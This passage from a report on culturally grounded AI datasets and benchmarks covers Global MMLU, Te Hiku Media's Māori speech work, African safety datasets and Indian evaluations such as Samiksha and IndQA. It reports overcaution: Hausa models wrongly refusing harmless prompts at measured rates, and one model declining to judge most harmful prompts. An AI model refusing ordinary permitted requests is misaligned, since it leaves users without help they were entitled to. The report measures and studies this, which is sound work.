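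The labels raised the score on NormAd, a test of etiquette, from 65.4% to 73.4%, and the score on a test of stereotypes from 41.3% to 47.3%. On BLEnD, a test of knowledge about everyday life in different countries, the score fell from 30% to 29%. A possible explanation is that labels help a model use what it has already learned but cannot supply missing facts.

Even the eight-point gain on etiquette appeared only when the model answered immediately. When it reasoned step by step first, the version trained with labels scored 64.7%, lower than the 68.6% for the version without them. These results come from single training runs, and the labels covered subjects and tasks as well as culture. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that cultural labels in particular improve a model, and it gives no reason to think they can replace people who know the culture.

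### What people found in a translated test

Companies often measure a model's skill in other languages with machine translations of MMLU, an English test of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Cohere For AI also led *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), a project with several universities and companies that checked the questions for cultural assumptions. About 200 paid and volunteer annotators read 2,850 of the English questions, 50 per subject, and marked those that required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect. At least three people read each question.

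They marked 28% of the questions. Western cultures made up 86.5% of the culture labels, and nearly three-quarters of those Western labels concerned the United States. North America and Europe made up 84.9% of the region labels. The section on moral judgement includes a reference to "moral standards in the US". A model can therefore lose marks in Yoruba for not knowing American law, however good its Yoruba is. The 28% figure gives each subject equal weight, but some subjects have far more questions than others, so the share in the full test may differ.

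The team also improved the translations. It translated the test with Google Translate, then had professionals correct four languages and volunteers correct parts of eleven more. For another ten, it used professional translations that OpenAI had bought. The remaining 16 languages still use the machine version. Editors changed 37% of the entries they reviewed. In a smaller test from the original Aya project, professionals edited between 41% and 87% of the prompts, depending on the language. One of those prompts asked which was a species of fish, "Bleak or Weary". In the Spanish machine translation, the choices became "discouraged or tired", so neither was correct.

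A bad translation can also raise a model's score. On the culturally sensitive questions in Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher on the machine translation than on the human one. Singh, Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models had learned much of their Yoruba from machine-translated text. If so, the higher scores reflect familiarity with machine-translated Yoruba rather than with the language people speak.

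The researchers argue that cultural questions distort comparisons between models. They ranked 14 models on the full sample, then on the culturally sensitive questions and on the rest. An average of 5.7 models per language changed rank on the sensitive questions, compared with 3.4 on the others. But the other questions make up 72% of the full sample, so their ranking was bound to be similar to the full sample's. Humanities also account for 56% of the sensitive questions and 10% of the others, and some models may be better at history than at physics. In a smaller version with equal numbers of both kinds, rankings still moved more on the sensitive questions, which supports the argument, though the difference in subjects may remain.

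Researchers still use translated tests. For their 2026 experiments, Sahu and colleagues used the smaller version of Global MMLU and a translated mathematics test that other researchers had revised. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026) applies automated quality checks to another translated collection, EU20. Such tests can reasonably compare a model's ability in mathematics or medicine across languages if fluent speakers have corrected them. They are a poor measure of whether a model suits a culture, because translating a question doesn't change its subject. A test built from a country's own school exams avoids this problem, but its scores are harder to compare with another country's.

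### Unpaid work and the lab's control

Aya's volunteers received certificates and project clothing when they reached 500, 1,000 and 5,000 contributions. However, the lab found no carrier that would deliver to Somalia or Yemen, and sending one T-shirt to Palestine would have cost $294.

If each entry took five minutes, the dataset represents about 17,000 hours of work. Paying for those hours at C$30 each, the rate Cohere paid the professionals who edited its smaller test, would have cost about C$510,000, not counting reviews and the ambassadors' meetings. A company could afford this more easily than most of the volunteers could work for nothing. Unpaid work also affects who takes part, since people with jobs, children or unreliable electricity have less time to give. On average, volunteers contributed on only five days.

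The lab did pay for some related work, but mostly in languages with larger markets. It paid editors and prompt writers in languages such as Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and none in Malagasy, Yoruba or Zulu. OpenAI, a commercial rival, had paid for its Yoruba test translation.

The organisers defend the project by saying that people did not join it for money. Singh, Vargus and colleagues describe motives of community, identity and social justice, and argue that open participation let in people whom universities and companies usually exclude. This defence has some merit. Only ten of the paper's 33 authors list Cohere or its lab as their employer, while 14 appear as members of the lab's volunteer community. Probably no company would have paid for 14,597 examples in Malagasy, either. But the volunteers' sincere wish to help their languages does not settle whether a company that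 sells language models should have paid them.

Aya is largely community-built, judged by who decided the content. Volunteers chose the subjects, wrote most of the answers, corrected one another and argued with the organisers about which dialects should count as languages. The lab chose which languages to prioritise, wrote the guidelines, designed the score, set the minimum for inclusion and decided what to do with the results. Wolof, a West African language, was not on the lab's original list and got into the dataset because volunteers contributed so much. But *Aya Model* (2024), which describes the model the lab trained on the data, reports that the developers left Wolof out because the model did not cover it.

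The lab released the dataset under a licence that lets anyone use it, even commercially. The Malagasy ambassador planned to use it for apps that would turn speech into text for people who cannot read, and needed no one's permission. Any company can also train on the volunteers' work without paying or asking them. Cohere kept more control over its own models' output. Its terms of use barred people from training other models on it, and Aakanksha and colleagues needed a special exception, even though most of them worked for the company or its lab.

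## Māori and African language projects: data controlled by speakers

Aya's volunteers and Iceland's government let anyone use their data, including companies that sell language models. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, also collected recordings from volunteers, but it kept control of them. Some African researchers have since written licences that require more of users in rich countries than of users in poor ones. Most of this work has produced speech recordings, translations and tests, and very little preference data, so its lessons for aligning a chatbot are partly inferred.

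### Recording te reo Māori

The Māori language has about 71,000 highly proficient speakers, or 1.5% of New Zealand's population. Te Hiku has recorded native-speaking elders since the 1990s and wanted software that could transcribe its archive. To train it, Te Hiku needed audio with matching text, so it asked Māori groups to record phrases and offered $5,000 to the group that sent the most. MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022) reports that the team contacted groups including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, and received 310 hours of speech within ten days. Te Mihinga Komene, an educator who recorded 4,000 phrases, said Te Hiku had promised to act as guardian of the recordings while the speakers continued to own them.

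The first speech recognition model learned from nearly 400 hours of this material. Te Hiku later expanded the training data to about 5,000 hours, some of it in English, because many Māori speakers switch between the two languages. It measures the model by word error rate:

Word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the correct transcript

The rate fell from 27% to 10%. A more recent article, *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), reports 92% accuracy for Māori and 82% for bilingual speech. The model has 120 million parameters, compared with 1,550 million for the large versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model.

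### What the error rate missed

Te Hiku built its own test, Te Taumata, because it considered the existing one, FLEURS, poor. FLEURS covers about a hundred languages with translated sentences from Wikipedia. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, reports that its Māori section has only four speakers, two of whom pronounce the language badly. The translator rendered "heavy" in "heavy traffic" with a word that means physically or emotionally heavy. Te Taumata has 37 speakers and uses radio interviews and community gatherings, where people interrupt each other and answer in one or two words.

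The part that matters most to Te Hiku features four speakers born before 1930, who learned Māori with little influence from English. Te Hiku wants learners to aspire to this way of speaking. As the model improved on these speakers, it became slightly worse on younger first-language speakers and on bilingual speech, and Te Hiku accepted the loss. Yet Duncan and colleagues describe younger first-language speakers and second-language learners as the people most likely to use such technology. The choice is reasonable for an organisation trying to restore a language, but a company trying to please most of its users would probably have chosen differently.

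Scores on FLEURS also got worse. Te Hiku takes this as further evidence that FLEURS is unsuitable, though the model may also have become more specialised in the speech that Te Hiku values.

Te Hiku did not release another version, despite its lower overall error rate, because it sometimes wrote *whakamua* ("forward") as *haka mua*, which makes no sense. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) explains that northern speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h" without changing the spelling. The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English had taught the model to link the h sound too strongly with the letter h. It solved the problem by adding about 90 hours of speech with more regional variety and over 500 hours of artificially mixed Māori and English.

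An average can hide such a fault. Suppose the affected speech makes up 10% of a test. If its error rate rises from 10% to 25% while the rate for everything else falls from 10% to 8%, the overall error rate still falls from 10% to 9.7% (0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 8%). A chatbot's average approval could also rise while people in one region liked it less. Te Hiku found the fault because people who knew the dialect read the transcripts as well as the scores.

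### What the Kaitiakitanga licence permits

In 2018, the multinational translation company Lionbridge wanted to pay Māori speakers to help develop speech recognition for their language. According to 1News' *Free te reo language software developer upset about multinational’s forays* (2018), Te Hiku objected that Māori should lead such work. Te Hiku already gave Māori developers free access to its own tools.

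Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* allows outsiders to use Te Hiku's language tools if their intentions fit Māori customs and values. Kaitiakitanga means roughly guardianship. People who submit their own data remain its guardians and decide whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service. The licence bans uses such as discrimination and surveillance, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*.

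The licence also explains why Te Hiku does not publish all its data. Most Māori and other Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from public data, so open access would mainly help those who already have computers and engineers. This fairly describes the AI industry, where a company can turn free recordings into a product far faster than a small radio station can.

The disadvantage for users is that they don't know in advance what they may do, as they would under an open licence, because Te Hiku has to judge whether their intentions are acceptable. Te Hiku also keeps the Te Taumata test private, although it collaborates with other researchers on Māori speech. This makes it hard for outsiders to check Te Hiku's 10% error rate, but it also makes it harder for a developer to train on the test and get a misleadingly good score.

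Te Hiku's licence can control only the material Te Hiku holds, so keeping that data private did not keep Māori out of commercial models. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori. That is more than three times as much Māori audio as Te Hiku had for its first model. Te Hiku's team asked who had given OpenAI this material and the right to build on it (quoted in Willison, 2023).

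### Indigenous data sovereignty and the CARE principles

Te Hiku's position belongs to a wider movement for Indigenous data sovereignty. Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, define this as the assertion of Indigenous peoples' rights and interests in data about them, their territories and their ways of life. The idea covers oral histories and clan knowledge, as well as the census and health records that governments hold. In 2018, Indigenous researchers and their allies met in Gaborone, Botswana, to draft four principles:

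- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should be able to use the data and gain from it as a group.
- Authority to control: they should decide the rules for the data, even when another organisation stores it.
- Responsibility: anyone who works with the data should build respectful relationships with the people it comes from and help them develop their own skills.
- Ethics: Indigenous peoples should judge the benefits, harms and future uses by their own values.

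The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance are meant to complement the FAIR principles, under which researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can meet all four requirements without benefiting the people it describes.

The CARE principles share only a name with the CARE preference dataset of Guo and colleagues.

Carroll and colleagues treat Indigenous nations as the holders of these rights, and many such nations have their own governing bodies. Te Hiku, for example, answers to five tribes. The principles are harder to apply to a language like Hausa, whose tens of millions of speakers are spread across several West African countries and have no common governing body.

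### African tests and the gap with English

Much of the work on African languages comes from Masakhane, a network of researchers whose name means "we build together" in isiZulu. Its members organise projects across countries, and speakers of the languages take part as researchers and co-authors as well as annotators. One result is *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests made by translating existing English questions on reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge into African languages. Models did much worse on these tests than in English. Like other translated tests, they measure skill in a language better than cultural fit.

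Several of the same people worked on *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a newer safety dataset with about 2,000 prompts in each of ten African languages. xAI's Grok 3 model wrote realistic local scenarios in English, then two harmless and two harmful prompts for each scenario. Three native speakers per language labelled every prompt safe or unsafe and, with a coordinator, chose its category of harm. Google's software translated the prompts, and annotators corrected the translations.

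The team also used a model to score several models' answers to the prompts in the African languages and in English on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
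| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B (adapted for African languages) | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| Tiny Aya Global (Cohere) | 49.0 | 79.6 | 35.2 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The safety gap has almost closed for the best model, but not for the small open models that a local developer could afford to run. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, may have favoured the top model because both are from OpenAI. The team chose it largely because it would do the task, whereas Claude Fable 5 returned no judgement on 71% of the harmful African-language prompts on which the team tried it.

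AfriGuard is better evidence about models' abilities than about African values. In four languages, the three annotators agreed on the safety of nearly every prompt. One Swahili pair consists of a harmless question about how to register a charity in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and a harmful request for a fraudulent email from the UN refugee agency's office there. The setting is local, but people almost anywhere would agree on which prompt is harmful. The researchers had also told teams with low agreement to review their labels, which may have removed some real disagreement.

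Local knowledge mattered more when annotators checked the scenarios. Wolof speakers judged only 86% of them culturally authentic, while every other team accepted nearly 99% or more. Grok may have been less accurate about Senegal, or the Wolof team may have been stricter.

### Preference data for Hausa

There are still few safety datasets for African languages, according to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). AfriGuard has no comparisons between answers, but HausaSafeLM does. For HausaSafeLM, described in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) machine-translated 10,000 prompts and their paired answers from an English preference dataset into Hausa. People then corrected 3,000 of the translations and replaced mentions of Western organisations with local ones.

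The preferences still came from the English dataset. The researchers also dropped four categories of harm, including privacy violations, that they considered irrelevant in a Hausa context. Some Hausa speakers might disagree, particularly those whose private messages have been exposed online.

They used the data to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, and had Google's Gemini judge the answers. Before training, the model refused all 500 harmful Hausa prompts, but Gemini rated the language of 96% of those refusals as poor. The model wrote too little usable Hausa to help with any request, harmful or not, so its refusals did not show that it was safe.

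| Training | Harmless prompts wrongly refused | Language quality of refusals (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 0.02 |
| Imitating 3,000 corrected answers | 40.5% | 0.24 |
| The same, then DPO on the preference pairs | 11.0% | 0.02 |
| Imitating all 10,000 answers | 24.5% | 0.35 |
| The same, then DPO on the preference pairs | 11.0% | 0.04 |

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that imitation teaches a model how to refuse in fluent Hausa and that preference training teaches it when to refuse. The first claim is well supported, but the second is doubtful because the models trained on preferences scored almost the same as the untrained one. Preference training may have just undone the earlier training. The experiment used one small model and a single judge, so it can't settle the question. It does suggest that a language community should pay for well-written answers, like those Iceland's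 volunteers produced, before paying for comparisons between answers.

### Licences that ask for something back

Many African datasets carry licences that let anyone use them for free. The lawyers Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino designed an alternative, the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL). Its terms depend on the user's country (Tarkowski, 2026, *An experiment in equitable data licensing*). Users in Africa, or in any other country the World Bank does not class as high-income, may use the data freely if they credit the source and share their own versions on the same terms. Users elsewhere must first provide a benefit that the dataset's owner names, such as money, access to computers, training or a role in developing the product.

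The first dataset under this licence contains speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about five million speakers. Its contributors chose the licence in workshops, after learning how the alternatives worked. A companion form records each contributor's role and percentage share, which would help divide any payment.

As of April 2026, this was still the only dataset using NOODL, so nobody knows whether foreign companies will pay or get data elsewhere. Tarkowski finds the rules on benefits vague and enforcement uncertain. Because NOODL classifies users by country, large Chinese AI companies can use the data without giving anything back. Lelapa AI, an African research lab, wrote a variant called Esethu that separates users in Africa from everyone else. That would require Chinese companies to give something back, but it would also put a university in Bangladesh in the same class as a company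 in California.

### How far the lessons carry over to preference data

The most useful lesson from Te Hiku is probably that people are more likely to contribute if they know the organisation and trust it to protect what they give, though prize money and competition between groups also helped. Trust should matter even more for preference data, because an annotator's choices between answers can reveal their religion or politics. In a small language community, age and village might be enough to identify an annotator, but the builder needs such details to see which groups disagree. A community organisation could keep the personal records and give developers only the totals for each group.

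Te Hiku's quality checks carry over less well to preference data. One person transcribes a recording, a senior language expert reviews it, and they discuss unclear passages until they agree. This works because the speaker said particular words, which careful listeners can usually identify. If the same two people disagreed about whether a daughter should defy her parents, the data ought to record their disagreement, and discussing the question until they agreed would hide it.

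The cost comparison is also misleading. A $5,000 prize for 310 hours comes to about $16 per hour of speech, not counting staff. Lambert estimates that each preference comparison costs $1 to $10, so the same prize would buy only 500 to 5,000 of them. Reading a phrase aloud takes a few seconds, while comparing two long answers takes much longer and tires people sooner.

Speech models and general chatbots differ most in whether a community can build them by itself. Te Hiku trained a small speech model on its own data and can offer people the tool without releasing the recordings. A general chatbot needs far more text than most languages have, so speakers with good preference data still need a base model from someone else. They could adapt an openly available model, although AfriGuard's results suggest it would write their language poorly. Or they could license the data to a large company, but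 they would find it hard to check how the company used the data or to have the data's effects removed from a finished model.

### The argument for speakers' control

The case for control by speakers begins with consent. Someone who reads phrases aloud to help children learn Māori has not agreed to help a foreign company sell software. Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* summarises a session in which Omino argued that communities should own their data, not just consent to its use. Ownership would let them refuse uses that nobody had imagined when they made the recordings.

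Speakers also notice errors that outsiders miss, such as broken northern spelling or the wrong word for heavy traffic. This claim is the best-supported part of the argument, though the evidence is mostly about language rather than values.

The evidence on sharing the gains is weaker. Partnerships with large companies can disappoint. In 2017, a campaign with Google and Vodafone collected more than 67,000 New Zealand place names for an app to help people pronounce them. Waatea News (2022) reports that Google eventually told its partners it could not deliver the app because its voice platform could not recognise Māori. A contract or licence could have given the community something in return, but there is no proof yet that NOODL can do this.

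### Who speaks for the community

For speakers to control their data, someone has to make decisions on their behalf. The Māori writer Karaitiana Taiuru praises Te Hiku's work but points out that it had a conflict of interest when it criticised Lionbridge, a competitor. Taiuru also argues in *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?* that no person or tribe owns te reo Māori, an official language that receives public money. Some speakers might have welcomed Lionbridge's payment, and by objecting on the community's behalf, Te Hiku also objected to their choice.

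Te Hiku's licence partly answers this criticism because it covers only the data and tools that Te Hiku looks after. Other Māori can record other speakers and set different terms. Keegan, who is responsible for a new Māori voice model, has taken a narrower approach to guardianship. According to *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values*, he is discussing it with three tribes and believes it should rest with them, not with the university. Omino's distinction between the communities that preserve a language and those that create datasets applies here because researchers can own their files without having the right to speak for everyone who uses the language.

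Narrow guardianship doesn't protect minorities within the group. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that Te Taumata is weighted toward the far north and that its bilingual section is mostly male, because men usually speak at the recorded gatherings. A speech model trained on this data may make more errors with women's speech. A similar imbalance in preference data could let men decide how a chatbot talks about women's work.

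Small panels make the problem worse. If one speaker in five considers a prompt harmful, a majority of three randomly chosen annotators will label it harmful only about 10% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). AfriGuard's Amharic and Oromo teams both judged scenarios set in Ethiopia, where relations between the two groups are often tense. Comparing their labels on prompts about ethnic conflict could reveal disagreements that each team's majority vote hides. A community can also publish results by region, age and sex, and let dissenters attach their judgements to the data even when they are outvoted.

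### Whether restricting data harms the language

Speakers may protect their data so well that the largest models never learn their language properly. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, which recommends collecting more text in neglected languages. Azime and colleagues report that a large web collection has about 2,400 megabytes of text in Swahili but only about five in Wolof, roughly as much as ten novels. One private archive could therefore be a large share of the Wolof text a model might learn from.

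Whisper is a partial answer, because OpenAI found plenty of Māori audio without Te Hiku's permission. But audio from the web may contain the mistakes that Te Hiku tried to avoid, so withholding good data could leave a model with mostly bad data. A community could release ordinary text and withhold sacred stories, personal recordings and records of individual preferences. Te Hiku's free tools for Māori developers also show that speakers can benefit from data they don't publish, at least for a specialised task.

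### Dependence on funders and technology companies

Many of these projects need outside money. New Zealand's government is funding Te Hiku's main AI project for seven years, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*, and the speech model uses software from the American chipmaker NVIDIA. AfriGuard received money from Google.org and the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets, and relied on xAI's model for its prompts. Okorie says that funders of African datasets typically require CC0, a legal tool that gives up all control over the data, which means the funder has chosen the licence before the speakers meet.

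Te Hiku's experience suggests that a project can accept outside money without giving up control. Te Hiku took public funds and used a company's software, but kept its recordings private and held back a model that failed on Te Hiku's own dialect. It also had advantages that a new project would lack, including a long-established archive, its own staff and close ties with local tribes. Keegan's voice model is in a weaker position because a New Zealand company donated hosting and computing power for only one year, after which the model's guardians will need another donor or a way to pay.

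## India: three kinds of builder testing models for one country

Te Hiku built its own test because it thought the existing one was poor, whereas India has many tests and little agreement on which to use. OpenAI, several publicly funded teams, and a partnership of researchers and nonprofit groups have each tested how well language models serve Indians. They chose different questions and graders, and the same model can rank first under one method and last under another.

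### How Samiksha got its questions

Samiksha had three builders. Karya, an Indian organisation that offers paid data work to rural and poor communities, recruited the workers. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which promotes public involvement in AI, helped design the study. Microsoft Research India advised on methods, ran the automated grading and helped analyse the results.

For *Samiksha*, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues began by interviewing 14 civil society organisations that work directly with communities on health, law, education or finance. (Their breakdown by field adds up to 13.) Seven had already launched chatbots. The researchers sorted what they heard into eight themes per field, such as maternal health, loans, and property and inheritance. The organisations supplied the ideas without pay, and the researchers decided on the final list.

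Paid native speakers then wrote questions that they would ask a chatbot or an expert. Language experts rejected any that were too general or sounded like exam questions. This left 23,785 questions in 11 languages (including Indian English), or about 540 for each combination of language and field. The speakers wrote the questions separately in each language, so the test avoids the problems of translation.

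The research team had some influence on what the workers asked. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes a health pilot in which a sample question about snake bites led several workers to write about rat bites. The team planned to stop giving examples for each topic but used them again in the main study, with an instruction to reject questions based directly on them.

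The organisations also disagreed about what makes a good answer. In the pilot, one favoured reassurance even if it was slightly misleading, while another wanted complete facts with references. Several said they could not speak for users. The researchers settled these disagreements themselves when they wrote the grading standard.

### A question about diabetes tablets

One Kannada speaker wrote that they had diabetes, did not feel like taking medication, and wanted to know how to control the disease without it. An exam-style question on the same subject might require a model to choose, from four options, the drug that doctors usually prescribe first for type 2 diabetes. A model that picks metformin gets full marks, but its answer does not show whether it would notice that this person might stop treatment, ask why, explain the danger in plain Kannada, or suggest food that a family in Karnataka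 cooks and can afford.

Samiksha's graders judged four things:

- Content: whether the answer is irrelevant, incomplete, too long or short of detail.
- Language: whether it has mistakes, badly chosen words, poor flow or unclear meaning.
- Trust: whether the grader would trust it completely, trust it after checking, or want an expert to check it.
- Local knowledge: whether it shows complete, partial or no understanding of the grader's local context.

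An answer scores 3 for content if it has no content problems, 2 if it has one and 1 if it has two or more. Language is scored the same way. Trust and local knowledge are also scored from 3 down to 1, and the overall score is the average of the four. Suppose a fluent answer to the diabetes question recommends salads and a gym. A grader might give it 2 for content because it lacks detail, 3 for language, 2 for trust and 1 for local knowledge. The overall score would be (2 + 3 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 2.

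A grader who thinks nobody in their area would ask the question can decline to judge local knowledge, and the researchers record this as −1. They do not say whether the formula includes that −1 in the average. If it does, an otherwise perfect answer gets only (3 + 3 + 3 − 1) / 4 = 2.

An exam can also catch errors that Samiksha misses. If an answer claimed that bitter gourd could replace the tablets, a grader who believed the claim could give full marks. Workers in the pilot struggled to judge whether medical facts were correct, so the researchers replaced that question with the one about trust, which partly measures how convincing an answer is. Specialists discussed a few answers in workshops, where health experts warned against offering home treatments alongside advice to seek urgent care, because frightened people may delay seeing a doctor. But the specialists rated too few answers to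 check the scores of 14 models.

### What the human graders preferred

Native speakers made about 150,000 assessments. They graded 14 of the 17 models, because the researchers dropped three for poor or unusable answers. One of the three, Param-1 from the publicly funded BharatGen project, is a small model whose Hindi answers were inconsistent. The native speakers scored some answers one at a time and also chose the better of two, and model judges did both tasks too.

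| Grading method | First place | GPT-5's place |
|---|---|---|
| People, one answer at a time | Qwen3-235B-Instruct (Alibaba) | Last of 14 |
| People, better of two | Gemma-3-27B (Google) | 2nd of 14 |
| Model judges, one answer at a time | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 1st of 17 |
| Model judges, better of two | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 1st of 14 |

When people rated single answers, the models scored close together, from 2.68 for the best to 2.43 for GPT-5. Among subjects, local knowledge had the largest gap between the best and worst models, at 0.30. Language affected the gap more than subject did, with a gap of 0.73 in Assamese compared with 0.17 in Kannada. Rankings within a language are uncertain, though, because nine of the models received only about 1,000 single-answer grades each, or around 90 per language.

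The average score was 2.57 out of 3, but when graders compared two answers, they called both bad 23.8% of the time and both good only 0.6% of the time. In Tamil, they called both bad in 39.3% of comparisons. The score out of 3 may overstate the models' quality because it starts at full marks and falls only when a grader identifies a particular fault.

Some faults came from assuming that a user's language identified their country. When a Bengali speaker asked whether it was safe to pay an electricity bill online, a model recommended bKash and Nagad, payment services used in Bangladesh. The mistake is understandable because the researchers had not told the models where the users lived, but the model could have asked. A translated exam would be unlikely to reveal this problem.

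Models made in India did not always rank high. When people scored single answers, all four of Alibaba's Qwen models finished in the top five. After Param-1 was dropped, people graded only two Indian models, Sarvam-M and Krutrim-2. Both date from 2025, and their makers' later models may do better.

### Where people and model judges disagreed

Four of the tested models also served as judges: Qwen3-235B-Instruct, Gemma-3-27B, Sarvam-M and Kimi-K2 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI). Bhat and colleagues give the number of automated evaluations as 1.6 million in one place and 1.3 million in another. If one judge's grading of one answer counts as one evaluation, the larger figure is more likely to be right, because four judges grading 16 models on all 23,785 questions would already make 1.52 million. That total leaves out any comparisons and the last model, which the judges graded in two languages.

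To measure how far the judges' rankings matched people's, the researchers used Kendall's tau, which checks every pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. The researchers found 0.27. Fourteen models make 91 pairs, so people and judges would have ranked about 58 pairs the same way and 33 differently. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce about 45 agreements.

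The clearest disagreement was over GPT-5, which Bhat and colleagues call the "GPT-5 paradox". They found its answers wordy, full of jargon and short of advice that Indians could act on. They suspect that the judges favour something in its style. This is plausible, but the same workforce ranked GPT-5 second when choosing between two answers. So part of the paradox comes from the difference between marking an answer's faults and comparing it with another. A long answer gives graders more faults to mark, but it may still be more useful than the alternative.

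A developer who trained a model on Samiksha's comparisons would push it towards answers like GPT-5's, while one who trained on its single scores would push it away from them, and both could truthfully claim to be following Indian users.

The judges were least credible on culture. They gave local knowledge their highest average mark, 2.72, although the researchers acknowledge that the judges lacked the context to assess it. When people did the rating, local knowledge most clearly separated good models from bad.

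Pariksha, which Microsoft and Karya ran before Samiksha, had found similar problems. It collected 90,000 human and 30,000 automated evaluations in ten languages, according to Microsoft. In the Hindi results in *PARIKSHA* (2024), the automated judge gave a perfect 5 to five of the top nine models in the human ranking. One of the five, Cohere's Aya-23 35B, was ninth in that ranking, with a human score of 4.15.

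In Samiksha's health pilot, scores from two model judges correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with people's scores. Adding more model judges would not fix this weak correlation with people's scores if the judges share the same errors.

Bhat and colleagues then tried to make two judges, Sarvam-M and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, agree more with human graders. Without retraining the models, they added to each judge's instructions examples of human grading from the same language and field as the answer being judged. Sarvam-M's tau rose by 80%. If it started near the overall figure of 0.27, it would have reached about 0.49, which means agreeing with people on roughly three pairs in four. GPT-5 also fell from first place to sixth in Sarvam-M's ranking. Qwen, which had matched people better to begin with, improved only slightly.

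This correction is useful and takes little effort, but it still left GPT-5 well above last place. The examples came only from cases where two people fully agreed, so they gave the judge little information about questions on which Indians disagree. The researchers do not say whether they removed the example answers before measuring the improvement. They conclude that model judges cannot replace people and would be risky to use in training without regular checks.

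### IndQA's experts and its filter

India is ChatGPT's second-largest market, and in November 2025 OpenAI released a test of its own. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many people use in conversation. The questions cover ten subjects, such as food, religion, law, literature and sport. The 261 Indian experts who wrote and reviewed them for OpenAI included a Telugu screenwriter, a chess grandmaster and a professor who studies the temples of Odisha, a state on the east coast.

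For every question, an expert wrote an ideal answer and a rubric that gives more points to more important criteria. Other experts reviewed the work and asked for changes until they approved it. A model then checks whether an answer meets each criterion. If three criteria carry 5, 3 and 2 points and an answer meets the first and last, it scores 7 out of 10.

A judge model can probably check for a particular fact more easily than it can decide whether an Indian user would trust an answer, as Samiksha's judges had to do. But the rubric fixes the standard in advance, so if an expert on a festival describes how one region or caste celebrates it, a tested model that describes another community's custom may lose points.

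OpenAI also tested every question on its own models GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5, and some on GPT-5, and kept only those that most of these models failed to answer acceptably. This leaves room to measure improvement, but it distorts comparisons between different companies' models.

Suppose an OpenAI model and a rival each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, with 450 of those in common. If OpenAI keeps only the 400 questions its own model failed, that model scores zero and the rival, which answered 150 of them, scores 37.5%. The filter creates this gap even though the two models did equally well on the full set. IndQA's actual filter is milder because it depended on several models and because answers can earn partial marks, but it also lowers OpenAI's scores relative to a rival's.

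Adda247, an Indian exam-preparation site, lists the scores at launch:

| Model | IndQA score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking High (OpenAI) | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking (Google) | 34.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking (Google) | 29.7% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 28.5% |
| o3 High (OpenAI) | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 20.3% |

These scores are for models from 2025, and all the companies have since released stronger ones. GPT-5's lead of 0.6 points over Gemini might have been larger without the filter. But OpenAI does not name the grading model, and if it is one of OpenAI's own, it may give higher scores to answers like those it would write. The scores can't show which effect is stronger.

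OpenAI warns that the filter may put its models at a disadvantage, and says it will use IndQA mainly to follow progress within a family of models. The filter affects that use too, because OpenAI selected questions that GPT-4o was likely to fail. A new OpenAI model not used in the filtering would tend to score higher than GPT-4o on these questions even if it were no better on questions about India in general.

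The filter also removes ordinary questions about bus passes or school admission if most of the models can answer them, however often Indians ask them. A score of 35% therefore doesn't mean GPT-5 fails two-thirds of Indian users' questions. Because IndQA's questions differ from one language to another, it can't be used to check whether OpenAI follows its own localisation rules, which require the same facts in every language.

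### What the government pays for and what researchers decide

India's government mostly decides who receives public support, whereas the Chinese government sets a pass mark for chatbots. By February 2026, the IndiaAI Mission, India's national AI programme, had chosen 12 organisations and consortia to build models, and it provides them with computing power. In its 2025 call for proposals, the Mission favoured models trained on Indian data and suited to India's languages and society, but it has not required developers to show this on a common test.

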